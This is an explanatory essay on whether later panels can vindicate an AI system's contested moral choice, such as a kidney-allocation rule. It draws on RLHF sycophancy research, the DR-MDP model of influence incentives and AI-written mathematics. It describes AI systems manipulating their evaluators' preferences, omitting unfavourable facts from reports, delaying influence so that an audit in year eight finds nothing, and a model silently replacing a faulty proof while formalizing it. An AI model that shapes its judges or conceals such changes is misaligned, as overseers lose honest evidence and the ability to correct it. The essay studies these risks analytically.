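# How an AI system judged by later generations could shape the judges who vindicate its moral choices

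## What does it mean for later judges to vindicate an AI's moral choice, and what would spoil their verdict?

People who make an unpopular moral choice sometimes defend it by saying that later generations will think it right. An AI system that makes or recommends moral choices could defend them in the same way. Vindication is a later judgment that people take as showing that a disputed choice was right. Whether they should take it that way depends on how the later judges came to approve of the choice. An AI system that answers people's questions, writes their summaries and advises their institutions may change the people who will later judge its choices.

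Suppose that a national health service lets an AI system decide which patients receive kidneys from dead donors. The system adopts the rule that each kidney goes to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it, however long others have waited. Most of the public rejects the rule, chiefly because old patients would seldom get a kidney. The health service keeps it anyway, on the understanding that a public panel will judge in ten years whether the system was right.

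The public hostility in the example is realistic, since a closely similar rule met strong opposition in the United States. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the US transplant network, worked for several years on a proposal called "life years from transplant". According to modelling presented in UNOS (2012), the most ambitious version, with kidneys shared nationally, would have gained 34,026 years of life and given 10% of the kidneys to patients over 50. Without national sharing, the gain was 25,794 years and the over-50s' share was 29%. The mildest option in the comparison gained 8,380 years and left them 52%. According to UNOS (2013), the board requested a review in 2003, public forums followed in 2007 and 2009, and a different proposal emerged in 2012. Public opposition had defeated the original one. Waiting time is still the main basis of the system that replaced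 it in 2014, as *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* notes, and patients tend to put waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life first, according to *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making*.

An AI system could also realistically weigh patients differently from the public. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the same 14 choices between two patients that an earlier study had given to people. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The models mostly sided with the human majority when only age or only drinking differed, but disagreed with it about dependents, and one consistently preferred the patient with fewer. The models' choices were also far more uniform. Across the 14 choices, people picked the minority option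 about 17% of the time, while the models in the comparison picked it between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, and further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's.

### Why anyone would wait for the verdict

A health service that defers the verdict must think that the present public could be mistaken. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) gives two arguments that the public is probably mistaken about something serious. The first is inductive. Nearly every past society committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely thought acceptable, and people today are in much the same position. The second is that small doubts add up. Someone who is 95% confident that each of 15 independent practices is not a moral catastrophe should be only about 46% confident that none of them is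 (0.95^15), and Williams thinks the real list is longer.

Both arguments assume that a society can be wrong about morality by some standard other than its own opinion, and Williams acknowledges that the historical premise is largely a personal impression. The arguments are also not enough on their own to defend the kidney rule. They give a reason to distrust today's judges, but if every generation so far has had blind spots, the panel that meets in ten years will probably have some too. To prefer the later judges, the health service must also assume that moral judgment tends to improve, or at least that it will improve on this question.

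Kidney medicine has its own example of judges who went wrong. In 1962 the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center asked a committee to decide who should receive dialysis, which was then scarce and expensive. Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, recounts that the committee chose patients mainly by "social worth", their expected contribution to society, and that bioethicists at once condemned this as discriminatory. The committee included physicians, nurses and civic leaders, much the sort of people a health service might invite onto a panel today.

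Other choices won general approval only after the event. In 1954, surgeons in Boston proposed taking a kidney from a healthy man, Ronald Herrick, and giving it to his dying identical twin. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Doctor Who Made Kidney Transplants Possible* describes the reaction as moral and religious outrage. Joseph Murray, who led the operation, recalled in Scientific American's *The Kindest Cut* that some of the people the team consulted "felt we should not play God". The recipient lived for eight more years, the donor lived to 79, and Murray received the Nobel Prize in 1990.

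This vindication is less clean than it looks, because much of what changed was knowledge of the facts. Critics in 1954 could not know whether the kidney would last or how losing one would affect the donor, and the results later resolved both doubts. The standard of judgment also changed. Koch and Tullius (2026), in *Joseph E Murray, MD*, describe how surgeons went from asking whether a patient had survived the operation to asking how long and how well the patient lived afterwards. They count Murray among the early transplant surgeons who put the newer standard into practice. So even in this case, Murray had some part in shaping the standard by which later generations judged him.

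Opinion on interracial marriage in the United States is a purer case of moral change, because no experiment was going to settle the question. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and White people in 1958, and 20% did in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court made such marriages legal nationwide. Approval did not reach a majority until 1997, and was 94% by 2021. A panel that met ten years after the ruling would have spoken for a public that still mostly disapproved.

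Approval can also fall after rising. In polls that Fortune (2026) reports, the share of Americans who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from about 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 62% in 2026. Panels drawn from the public in 2022 and 2026 would have leaned the same way by different margins, but on a more evenly divided question, a shift of that size could reverse the result. Anyone who promises to abide by a later verdict therefore has to pick a date, and the polls cannot show which year's public judges the question best.

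### How an AI system could change the panel

The kidney system has a motive, in a loose sense, to care about the panel if the panel's approval affects its training. In training, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to produce more outputs like the ones that scored well. The score is the reward, and whoever supplies it is the evaluator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for chatbots, human evaluators compare responses to the same question and pick the better one, and developers turn those picks into the reward, as *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) explains. The panel meets only once a decade, but its approval could still affect training. Developers might build new systems from the ones whose rules panels approved, or train the current system on monthly surveys that stand in for the panel.

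In the same paper's mathematical model of this kind of comparison, a system can improve its chance of reward by giving the answer the evaluator already leans towards, which the paper interprets as sycophancy. For the kidney system, sycophancy would mean dropping the unpopular rule. If it keeps the rule, it can gain approval only if the judges' views change.

The system could sway the judges by persuasion, changing what people think of the rule. Suppose that for ten years it answers questions from patients, journalists and teachers. It always gives a good argument for counting years of life, and it never makes the case for waiting one's turn as well as a defender of that case would. By the time the panel meets, its members have heard one side argued skilfully many times and the other hardly at all.

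A preference shift changes what a person wants or values, rather than what they believe about the facts, and it can happen without any argument about kidneys. Suppose the same system runs the health service's app, which shows users an estimate of their remaining healthy years when they open it and congratulates them when the number rises. After a decade, many users habitually measure a life in years and care less than they once did about fairness to someone who has been waiting. A panel of these users could know every relevant fact and sincerely approve of the rule.

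*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a domestic example. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health leads to more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the request might have been horrified. The paper groups everything that affects a person's evaluation (preferences, beliefs, emotions) into one "cognitive state". This simplifies the mathematics, because a system that gains approval by changing this state scores equally well whichever part it changes.

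The kidney system might instead control what the panel knows. It compiles the annual transplant report, which counts the years of life gained but not the patients over 50 who died waiting. It might also screen applicants for the panel, which would affect what the panel knows by determining whose knowledge and experience reach the discussion. Even if it does not, fewer of the patients the rule passed over will be able to serve on the panel or testify to it, because they are less likely to be alive in ten years.

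A system can influence its later judges without planning to or intending to mislead anyone. For example, relatives of patients might rate the system's explanations of the rule. Some explanations happen to mention the 68-year-old who has waited six years and will now wait longer, and others leave her out. If the relatives find the second kind more reassuring and rate it higher, training makes it more common. After enough rounds, the system hardly ever mentions older patients, although nobody asked for that and the system need not have anything like a goal of hiding them. Whether training also favours slower and more elaborate influence depends partly on how far into the future effects count towards the reward.

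The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms: current methods such as RLHF may reward models for manipulating users, and so unintentionally produce more manipulative outputs. It also cites studies in which developers trained models directly on whether a user had been convinced, and the models became more persuasive. The report says there is limited evidence on how large such effects will be.

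### What the panel's approval is evidence of

A system can influence its judges without spoiling their verdict. If it taught the panel something true and relevant about kidney patients, that would influence the panel and might well make it a better judge. Scientific publishing now has a similar problem telling good influence from bad, because authors can repeatedly revise a paper in response to an AI reviewer's comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) distinguishes changes that mainly improve the scientific work from changes that mainly target how the evaluator responds to it. A single round of revision can do both. The paper mentions one study in which repeated feedback from a model led to genuine corrections and also exposed preferences that authors could exploit.

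Later judges' verdict in favor of an AI's moral choice is earned if they would probably have withheld their approval had the choice been wrong. The verdict is manufactured if the AI brought about the approval and would have got it whether or not the choice was right. A right choice can still receive a manufactured verdict, but that approval gives no reason to believe the choice was right.

Suppose the kidney rule has a 0.3 probability of being right before the panel meets, and a panel that the system has not shaped approves 80% of right rules and 20% of wrong ones. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliably a public panel tells right moral rules from wrong ones. Among 100 rules like this one, 30 would be right and 70 wrong, and the panel would approve 24 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Since 24 of the 38 approved rules are right, the panel's approval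 raises the probability that the kidney rule is right from 0.3 to about 0.63.

If the system secures 90% approval for right and wrong rules alike, the panel approves 27 of the 30 right rules and 63 of the 70 wrong ones. The probability that an approved rule is right is then 27 out of 90, or 0.3, the same as before the panel judged it. In a less extreme case, the system's influence raises approval to 90% for right rules and 60% for wrong ones. The panel then approves 27 right rules and 42 wrong ones, and its approval raises the probability only to about 0.39.

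| Panel | Approves a right rule | Approves a wrong rule | Overall chance of approval | Probability that an approved rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 80% | 20% | 38% | 0.63 |
| Partly shaped | 90% | 60% | 69% | 0.39 |
| Fully shaped | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.30 |

How much a panel's approval reveals about a rule depends on the ratio between its approval rates for right and wrong rules, which is 4 to 1 for the unshaped panel, 1.5 to 1 for the partly shaped one and 1 to 1 for the last. Teaching the panel to tell good rules from bad would raise this ratio, whereas manufacturing a verdict lowers it. A verdict can also be partly manufactured. The partly shaped panel's approval still carries some information, although the panel approves most wrong rules. Across the three panels, the overall chance of approval rises from 38% to 69% to 90%, so a system rewarded for approval does better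 at each step while the health service learns less from the result.

Panels can be poor judges even when no AI system has influenced them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between hypothetical kidney patients and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. The 404 participants who validly completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same comparison about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some of those changes may reflect better thinking and others tiredness, but the researchers found that they could seldom tell which from a person's record of choices, even over several sessions.

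If the unshaped panel's verdict flipped at random a fifth of the time, it would approve 68% of right rules and 32% of wrong ones, and approval would raise the probability that a rule is right to about 0.48. This loss is smaller than the loss from partial shaping and easier to repair, because independent lapses tend to cancel out in a large panel. Ten years of influence from a single system pushes most members the same way, so adding members who lived through the same ten years does little good.

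The calculation assumes that a rule is right or wrong regardless of what the panel thinks, which some moral philosophers would dispute. The unshaped panel rejects 6 right rules and 56 wrong ones, and the partly shaped panel rejects 3 right rules and 28 wrong ones. In both cases, a rejected rule has a probability of about 0.10 of being right. With these figures, the system's influence makes the panel's approval weaker evidence that a rule is right but leaves its rejection as informative as before. If the members reject the kidney rule after hearing it defended for ten years, the health service should give that rejection as much weight as one from a panel the system had never influenced.

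## Why can a moral verdict be manufactured when a proof cannot?

Mathematicians sometimes wait a long time for approval too. Later generations judge whether their proofs are correct and whether a new definition, axiom or kind of number was worth introducing. Persuasion can have very little influence on judgments of correctness. It can influence judgments of worth more, though not as much as it can influence moral verdicts, because mathematicians can look at what a new idea has helped people prove.

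### What a proof checker settles

A proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and every later step has to follow from the axioms or from earlier steps. If a step does not follow, a brilliant lecture cannot make it valid, and any careful reader can find the gap. In the 1964 version of "What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?", reprinted in his *Collected Works Volume II* (1989), the logician Kurt Gödel observes that once the axioms are precise, the question of what follows from them is purely one of manipulating symbols. Even a mathematician who rejects the theory has to accept that this question makes sense.

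Software can now check proofs. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems write out a proof in enough detail for a computer to test every step. Lean has no preferences for anyone to shift, so an AI system can get a proof accepted only by supplying valid steps.

But Lean checks only what someone has written in Lean, which may differ from the argument people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model replaced it with a valid one based on the correct factors, without saying so. Lean accepted the new proof, although the original was still wrong.

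They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which was announced in September 2026. For example, one estimate in the written paper is stronger than its counterpart in Lean. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

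People still have to judge whether the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about, and an AI system could mislead them about that. A whole profession could believe a bad proof for years. But their belief would not make the proof valid, and one sceptic could expose the error without first winning anyone's agreement.

### What makes a new idea worth having

The continuum problem is the question of how many points there are on a line. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, conjectured in 1878 that the answer is the next size of infinity after that of the whole numbers. Gödel showed that mathematicians cannot disprove this from the standard axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it from those axioms either. They would have to add an axiom to settle the question, and they would need a reason other than a proof to accept it.

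Gödel thought there were two possible reasons to accept a new axiom. It might spell out what people already mean by a set. Failing that, mathematicians could judge it by its "success" (quoted in McCallum 2017, *Which axioms of set theory are intrinsically justified?*). Success meant fruitful consequences, above all "verifiable" ones. These are results that mathematicians can also prove without the new axiom, but whose proofs are much simpler and easier to find with it. If an axiom produced enough such results, mathematicians would have to accept it at least as firmly as a well-established theory in physics.

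Because the consequences are "verifiable", even opponents of the new axiom can check them. Someone who thinks the axiom is nonsense can prove the same results by older means, and could find out if it had led to a false one. Gödel still thought that success showed only that an axiom was probably true. According to *Kurt Gödel and the Logic of Concepts* (2024), he hoped that people who accepted an axiom for its consequences would eventually see why it was true.

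Complex numbers passed this sort of test long before Gödel described it. They involve square roots of negative numbers, which seem impossible, since squaring an ordinary number never gives a negative result. Gerolamo Cardano calculated with such roots in 1545 and dismissed the result as useless. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli applied them to the equation x³ = 15x + 4, for which the standard formula gives

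x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Bombelli treated √−1 as a number that obeys the usual rules of arithmetic. The two cube roots then come out as 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. A reader who considers √−1 meaningless can still put 4 into the original equation and get 64 on both sides.

Many mathematicians stayed uneasy about complex numbers until the nineteenth century. By 1896, when Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin used them to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, few doubted their value. The theorem concerns only whole numbers, and in 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs of it that avoid complex numbers. This is a nearly perfect example of a verifiable consequence. Cardano and Bombelli had taught later mathematicians a new way to calculate, but they had no control over how the primes are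 distributed.

Cantor's case is more mixed. He claimed that some infinite sets are larger than others, and Leopold Kronecker, a leading mathematician in Berlin, strongly opposed his work. Sceptics could check one of his early results. In 1874 Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than solutions to polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, so some real numbers solve no such equation. Joseph Liouville had already constructed numbers of this kind in 1844 without using Cantor's ideas.

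Other mathematicians then settled many of the questions that the theory raised. *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (Viale, 2023) lists several of the answers. Felix Bernstein and Richard Dedekind proved in the late 1890s that two sets are equal in size if each is at least as large as the other. Between 1905 and 1914, Philip Jourdain, Felix Hausdorff and others worked out general rules for adding and multiplying infinite sizes. Cantor showed in 1883 that no set in one simple family could refute his conjecture about the line, and by 1917 his successors had extended this result to much larger families. Cantor could inspire this work but could not make the proofs succeed.

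Some of Cantor's vindication was less independent. Later mathematicians learned set theory as students, which probably made it seem more natural to them than it had to Kronecker. L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought mathematical objects exist only as human constructions, rejected most of Cantor's larger infinities as meaningless, and no theorem could refute him because he disputed what the theorems were about. The continuum problem is still open, and according to *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026), none of the standard axioms about very large infinite sets decides it. The paper argues that success can guide the choice between rival axioms in arithmetic, but only for someone who accepts the prevailing standards of mathematical evidence. Even in mathematics, the judges bring standards that their education has shaped.

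### How an AI system could make its own ideas look fruitful

An idea can prove fruitful only if people work on it. *Naming the largest number* (2018) lists the kinds of evidence that philosophers cite for an axiom, including new proofs of old theorems, powerful new ways of solving old problems and explanatory power. Influence over the field could distort most of this evidence. Suppose an AI system introduces a definition and then writes most of the papers in one branch of mathematics for ten years. It uses the definition in every paper, never tries a rival one, and leaves out the problems on which the definition failed. Students learn the subject from these papers. By then, thousands of theorems mention the definition and the proof checker Lean has checked them all, yet a rival definition might have done better.

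OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how some of this could happen. It contained 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof could contain mistakes.

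Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three. People could see that the sign was wrong without agreeing on how important the papers were or whether AI should be writing them.

The significance of the release is harder to judge because OpenAI controlled much of the evidence. The company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It did not publish the prompts or the problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, argues that the failures should also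 be public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a method solves most of the problems in its area or only the few that were published. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself. If it did, those answers are weaker evidence of fruitfulness than answers to questions that people had already tried and failed to solve.

Readers could not easily form their own view either. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. Still, Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes a mathematician who said that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for one of the results, and a researcher at the rival company Anthropic who called the release the most significant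 moment in mathematical history. Both spoke while experts were only beginning to absorb the papers, so their verdicts could not have been based on later work.

Money and attention may also affect the slower verdict. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI-produced results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes some mathematicians leaving universities for AI companies. OpenAI also set up the independent panel of mathematicians that advises it on releases, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel has urged companies to disclose their prompts and not to use results as marketing. These are mostly ordinary ways to support research,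 and none shows that OpenAI or its model set out to inflate the work's importance, but they give one company considerable influence over what other mathematicians will study.

An AI's influence over its judges can achieve less when the problem is an old one. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially with their size. According to Inc. Russia, hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, and two of the computer scientists who helped formulate it, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, are among the three experts checking the disproof. OpenAI has published both the argument and a Lean version. If these hold up, Impagliazzo and Paturi will have to give up their own conjecture, even if they are attached to it.

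In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed to have a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Anyone outside the committee who believes the claim is trusting the company and the committee, much as a kidney patient might trust a health service that praised its own rule for allocating kidneys.

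### What could play the part of theorems in ethics

To vindicate the kidney rule as Bombelli's equation helped to vindicate complex numbers, the health service would need results that the rule's opponents could check for themselves and would accept as evidence for it. The most obvious evidence is the rule's effect on welfare, which includes facts such as how long patients live after a transplant and how many die waiting. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, recommend scoring AI advice on this kind of evidence, with outcome measures fixed in advance, rather than on how satisfied people are with the advice. This would stop the kidney system from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results. But they concede that someone has to choose which outcome counts, and that this choice is a question of values when people disagree about the goal.

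The US modelling of kidney rules shows how much can depend on that choice. Compared with the mildest option, the stronger one without national sharing would have gained 17,414 more years of life but cut the over-50s' share of the kidneys by 23 percentage points, or about 757 years gained for each point lost. On these two measures alone, a panel willing to give up 900 years of life to protect one point of older patients' share should prefer the mildest option, and a panel willing to give up only 600 should prefer the stronger one. No medical record contains the right figure, and an app that taught its users to measure a life in years could move them from 900 to 600 and reverse the verdict without changing any medical fact.

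A moral idea might also prove itself by resolving a practical conflict. Some patients have a relative who is willing to donate a kidney but is not a match. In a paired exchange, two such patients swap donors, so both receive a kidney and nobody buys one. This allows more transplants while respecting the objection to selling organs, and in 2007 the US Congress confirmed that these swaps do not break the ban on organ sales. Anyone can count the transplants and check that no money was exchanged. Whether a swap is itself a kind of payment remains a moral question, but people who want more transplants and people who object to selling organs could both accept the arrangement without first changing their values.

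The kidney rule does not resolve its conflict this way, since younger patients gain what older patients lose. The health service could point to a fall in complaints, which is also easy to count. But patients may have stopped complaining because they think the rule is fair, because they have given up, or because the system's explanations left out their grounds for complaint. To treat the fall as a success, the panel would have to decide that the patients had good reason to be content, and the system could influence that decision too.

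Moral judgments can also support one another. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Part of this fit is logical. If a panel member believes that age should never affect medical priority and that children should receive kidneys first, anyone can show her that these beliefs contradict each other. But deciding which one to give up requires a further moral judgment. Many different sets of beliefs are consistent, so a system with enough influence could bring the surrounding judgments into line with its rule. If the same AI system also advised on intensive-care beds and cancer drugs, and always counted years of life, then after ten years the kidney rule would fit with everything else the panel had learned to accept. Similarly, a new mathematical definition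 can look fruitful because its inventor uses it in every paper.

Testimony from the people affected can reveal facts that nobody else could report. In 1845, Frederick Douglass published an account of his enslavement in Maryland. He named his owners, partly because some listeners doubted that so eloquent a speaker had ever been a slave. A. C. C. Thompson, who had known those owners, wrote a letter to a newspaper defending them and confirmed in it that he had known Douglass as a slave. Readers who accepted the account still needed a moral premise, such as that whipping a person or separating a child from his mother is a serious harm, but most already held one.

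Testimony about the kidney rule would be less decisive. A 68-year-old can report truthfully that she waited six years and then lost her place to someone younger. Listeners could check the dates and still disagree about whether her wait gave her a claim to the kidney. Her own view could also have changed, if ten years of using the app had led her to think that giving a kidney to someone with so few years left was a poor use of it.

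### Whether ethics has enough to go on

Moral disputes usually involve facts that can be checked, and the opposing sides often share the values that turn those facts into a verdict. Critics and supporters of the 1954 kidney transplant could agree that it would be wrong to harm a healthy donor for little benefit, so both could treat the outcome as evidence, and persuasion could not have kept the donor alive. Mathematics also depends on unproved premises, such as the axioms of set theory, so needing one does not by itself make a moral argument's conclusion arbitrary.

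But these checks tend to fail where the dispute is most purely moral. Supporters and opponents of the kidney rule could both accept the forecast that it would save many years of life and send fewer kidneys to older patients. Giving the panel the actual results before it votes would correct any mistakes in that forecast, but the panel would still have to decide how to weigh the gain against the loss. Repeated trials would not help much either, since each would only measure the same gain and loss again. Set theorists face a similar difficulty with the continuum problem, but they can leave it open for another century, while the health service has to give each kidney to somebody.

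Mathematicians also have a protection that the panel lacks. If an AI system changed their taste and led them to overvalue its definition, the theorems would stay true and the old unsolved problems would stay unsolved, so a later generation with different taste could use both to reassess the definition. If the kidney system changes how people weigh years of life against waiting, it changes the standard they would use to decide whether the facts support the rule. Whatever makes moral claims true, the panel has no list of old moral problems with agreed tests for a solution.

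How much a moral verdict depends on facts the system cannot control therefore varies with the dispute. If a rule's opponents expected disaster, ten good years are evidence in its favour. But the kidney rule's opponents expected roughly what the modelling predicted. If the results match the forecast and a public that once rejected the rule now approves of it, the results cannot explain the change. People may have thought harder about fairness, or the system may have changed what they care about, and the survival figures would be the same in either case.

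## When does a reward based on later verdicts make it pay to change the judges?

Whether the kidney system would get more reward by changing the panel depends largely on whose standards set its reward and how many future steps it takes into account. Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice and the assistant that soothed her out of her diet, studied both factors with a mathematical model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

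### An evaluator who can change

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the world is in some state s at each step and the system takes an action a. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and a reward function R(s, a) gives the points for the step. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. Chess fits this description because checkmate counts as a win throughout the game.

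The DR-MDP adds θ, the evaluator's "cognitive state" of preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R(s, a; θ), so the same people can reward the same action differently at different times. The transition probabilities now cover both θ and s, so an action can change the evaluator as well as the rest of the world.

An ordinary decision process could treat θ as another part of the world and include it in s, but Carroll and colleagues argue that somebody would still have to decide whose standards apply. If a patient disliked an explanation on Monday but likes it by Friday, the developers need a rule for which opinion sets Monday's reward.

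The choice of rule matters most when a DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no single policy is best by the standards of every state the evaluator could reach. In symbols, no single policy maximises the expected value of Σ R(s, a; θ) for every reachable θ. The kidney case is normatively ambiguous if today's public would always put waiting time first and the public that the app produces would always put years of life first.

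Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with doing nothing. People change their minds for many reasons, so even if the system did nothing, the evaluator's state could develop in various ways, each with some probability. A policy influences the evaluator if it changes these probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the evaluator.

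This definition does not require intention. An objective that rewarded a system only for acting at random would create an influence incentive if random actions happened to shift people's preferences, even though nobody's preferences affected the score. The definition also does not distinguish teaching people from misleading them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he rates them at 100 and −100. The natural Bob would not want to be shown the theories even if he already believed them, and the believer would want to be shown them even if he stopped believing. No policy suits both, so the case is normatively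 ambiguous.

Moment-by-moment scoring counts each step by the standards Bob holds at that step. The total is

Σ R(s(t), a(t); θ(t)), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

The natural Bob still scores the first step of influence, and he gives it −100. A believer scores every later step and gives 100 each time. Over H steps, constant influence therefore earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 to 0), but influence earns more over three (100 to 30), and its lead then grows by 90 points a step. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long horizon have roughly this kind of reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

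One could argue that the system should convert Bob because, if the scores are accurate, the believer gains far more than the natural Bob loses. Carroll and colleagues answer that this relies on two disputed assumptions, that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments and that a point from one version of a person is worth as much as a point from another. Letting the natural Bob object more strongly would not help, because the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

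Moment-by-moment scoring can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, the original evaluator gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the changed evaluator gives them 25 and 20. Both evaluators prefer inaction. But over ten steps, doing nothing scores only 50, while influencing on every step except the last scores 185, because the changed evaluator gives both actions higher scores.

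### When only the last judge counts

Final reward scores the whole course of action by the standards the evaluator holds at the end of it. The formula is the same except that θ(H) replaces θ(t):

Σ R(s(t), a(t); θ(H)), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

For Bob, this removes the initial loss of reward. One step of influence makes him a believer, who gives that step 100, while the natural Bob gives a step of doing nothing 10. Influence therefore yields more reward than doing nothing at a horizon of one step.

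| Horizon (steps) | Doing nothing, either method | Constant influence, scored moment by moment | Constant influence, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Final reward formalizes vindication by later judges. If the health service lets a panel decide in ten years, the panel's standards will then be θ(H), and it will apply them to everything the system has done, including what it did to the panel. The standards of today's public are θ(0), and the public's objections to being changed are not counted in the sum.

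For this reason, Carroll and colleagues expect final reward to give a system even more of a "carte blanche" for influence than moment-by-moment scoring does. If the natural Bob gave the conspiracy material −10,000 instead of −100, moment-by-moment scoring would favour constant influence only once the horizon reached 113 steps, while final reward would still favour it at a horizon of one step.

Influence does not always win under final reward. If the natural Bob had given 150 points to being left alone, doing nothing would have beaten influence by 150 to 100. Final reward also has a sensible rationale, since people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. In the paper's example, readers prefer clickbait to ordinary news at first, then become disillusioned with the service that showed it to them. A system that looks one step ahead and uses the reader's standards at the time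 earns the most reward by showing clickbait. Under final reward, news earns more, because readers score the clickbait after it has disappointed them. But the same rule also counts Bob's verdict after the system has converted him.

Final reward can also favour delaying the influence. In the earlier example, the evaluator scored doing nothing at 5 and influencing it at 0 before the change, and at 25 and 20 after it. Over ten steps, the best course is to do nothing for nine steps and influence the evaluator on the tenth. The changed evaluator then gives 25 to each of the first nine steps and 20 to the last, a total of 245. A kidney system in this position could behave impeccably for nine years and influence its evaluators only in the tenth, so an audit in year eight would find no influence.

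Real training seldom matches either formula exactly. In ordinary RLHF, a rater reads a whole response before judging it. If each word is a step, she scores every step by the standards she holds at the end, much as in final reward. If the whole response is a single step, the same procedure looks like training with a horizon of one. Carroll and colleagues offer these as rough comparisons that depend on simplifying assumptions. By the same reasoning, monthly public surveys would reward the kidney system roughly moment by moment, while the panel's verdict would work as a final reward.

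### How far ahead the reward reaches

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for moment-by-moment scoring (Theorem 1). It covers finite, deterministic DR-MDPs in which the evaluator has two possible states, old and new, and starts in the old one. The evaluator becomes new only if the system takes a particular action in a reachable state, and never changes back.

The theorem uses a policy's long-run average reward, r̄. This is the limit, as h grows, of the total reward over h steps divided by h. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε > 0,

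r̄(π; new) − max r̄(π′; old) > ε,

where r̄(π; new) starts from the moment after the change, and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the evaluator. Then for any long enough horizon, every policy with the highest moment-by-moment reward changes the evaluator. In words, if a system could earn more per step from the new evaluator than it ever could from the old one, then changing the evaluator eventually pays. The cost of bringing about the change is fixed, while the advantage afterwards keeps adding up.

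Suppose the public is surveyed monthly, and a campaign to change how people think about kidneys annoys them. It lowers the system's score on the first survey by 30 points but raises its score on each later one by 1. The campaign lowers the system's total score by 19 points if training counts one year of surveys, but raises it by 89 if training counts all ten years.

The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but the sums above show directly that influencing him increases the reward. The theorem also does not cover final reward, and it concerns the best-scoring policy, which training might never find. If influence requires a large sacrifice for a small gain, a "long enough" horizon could be longer than any real system has.

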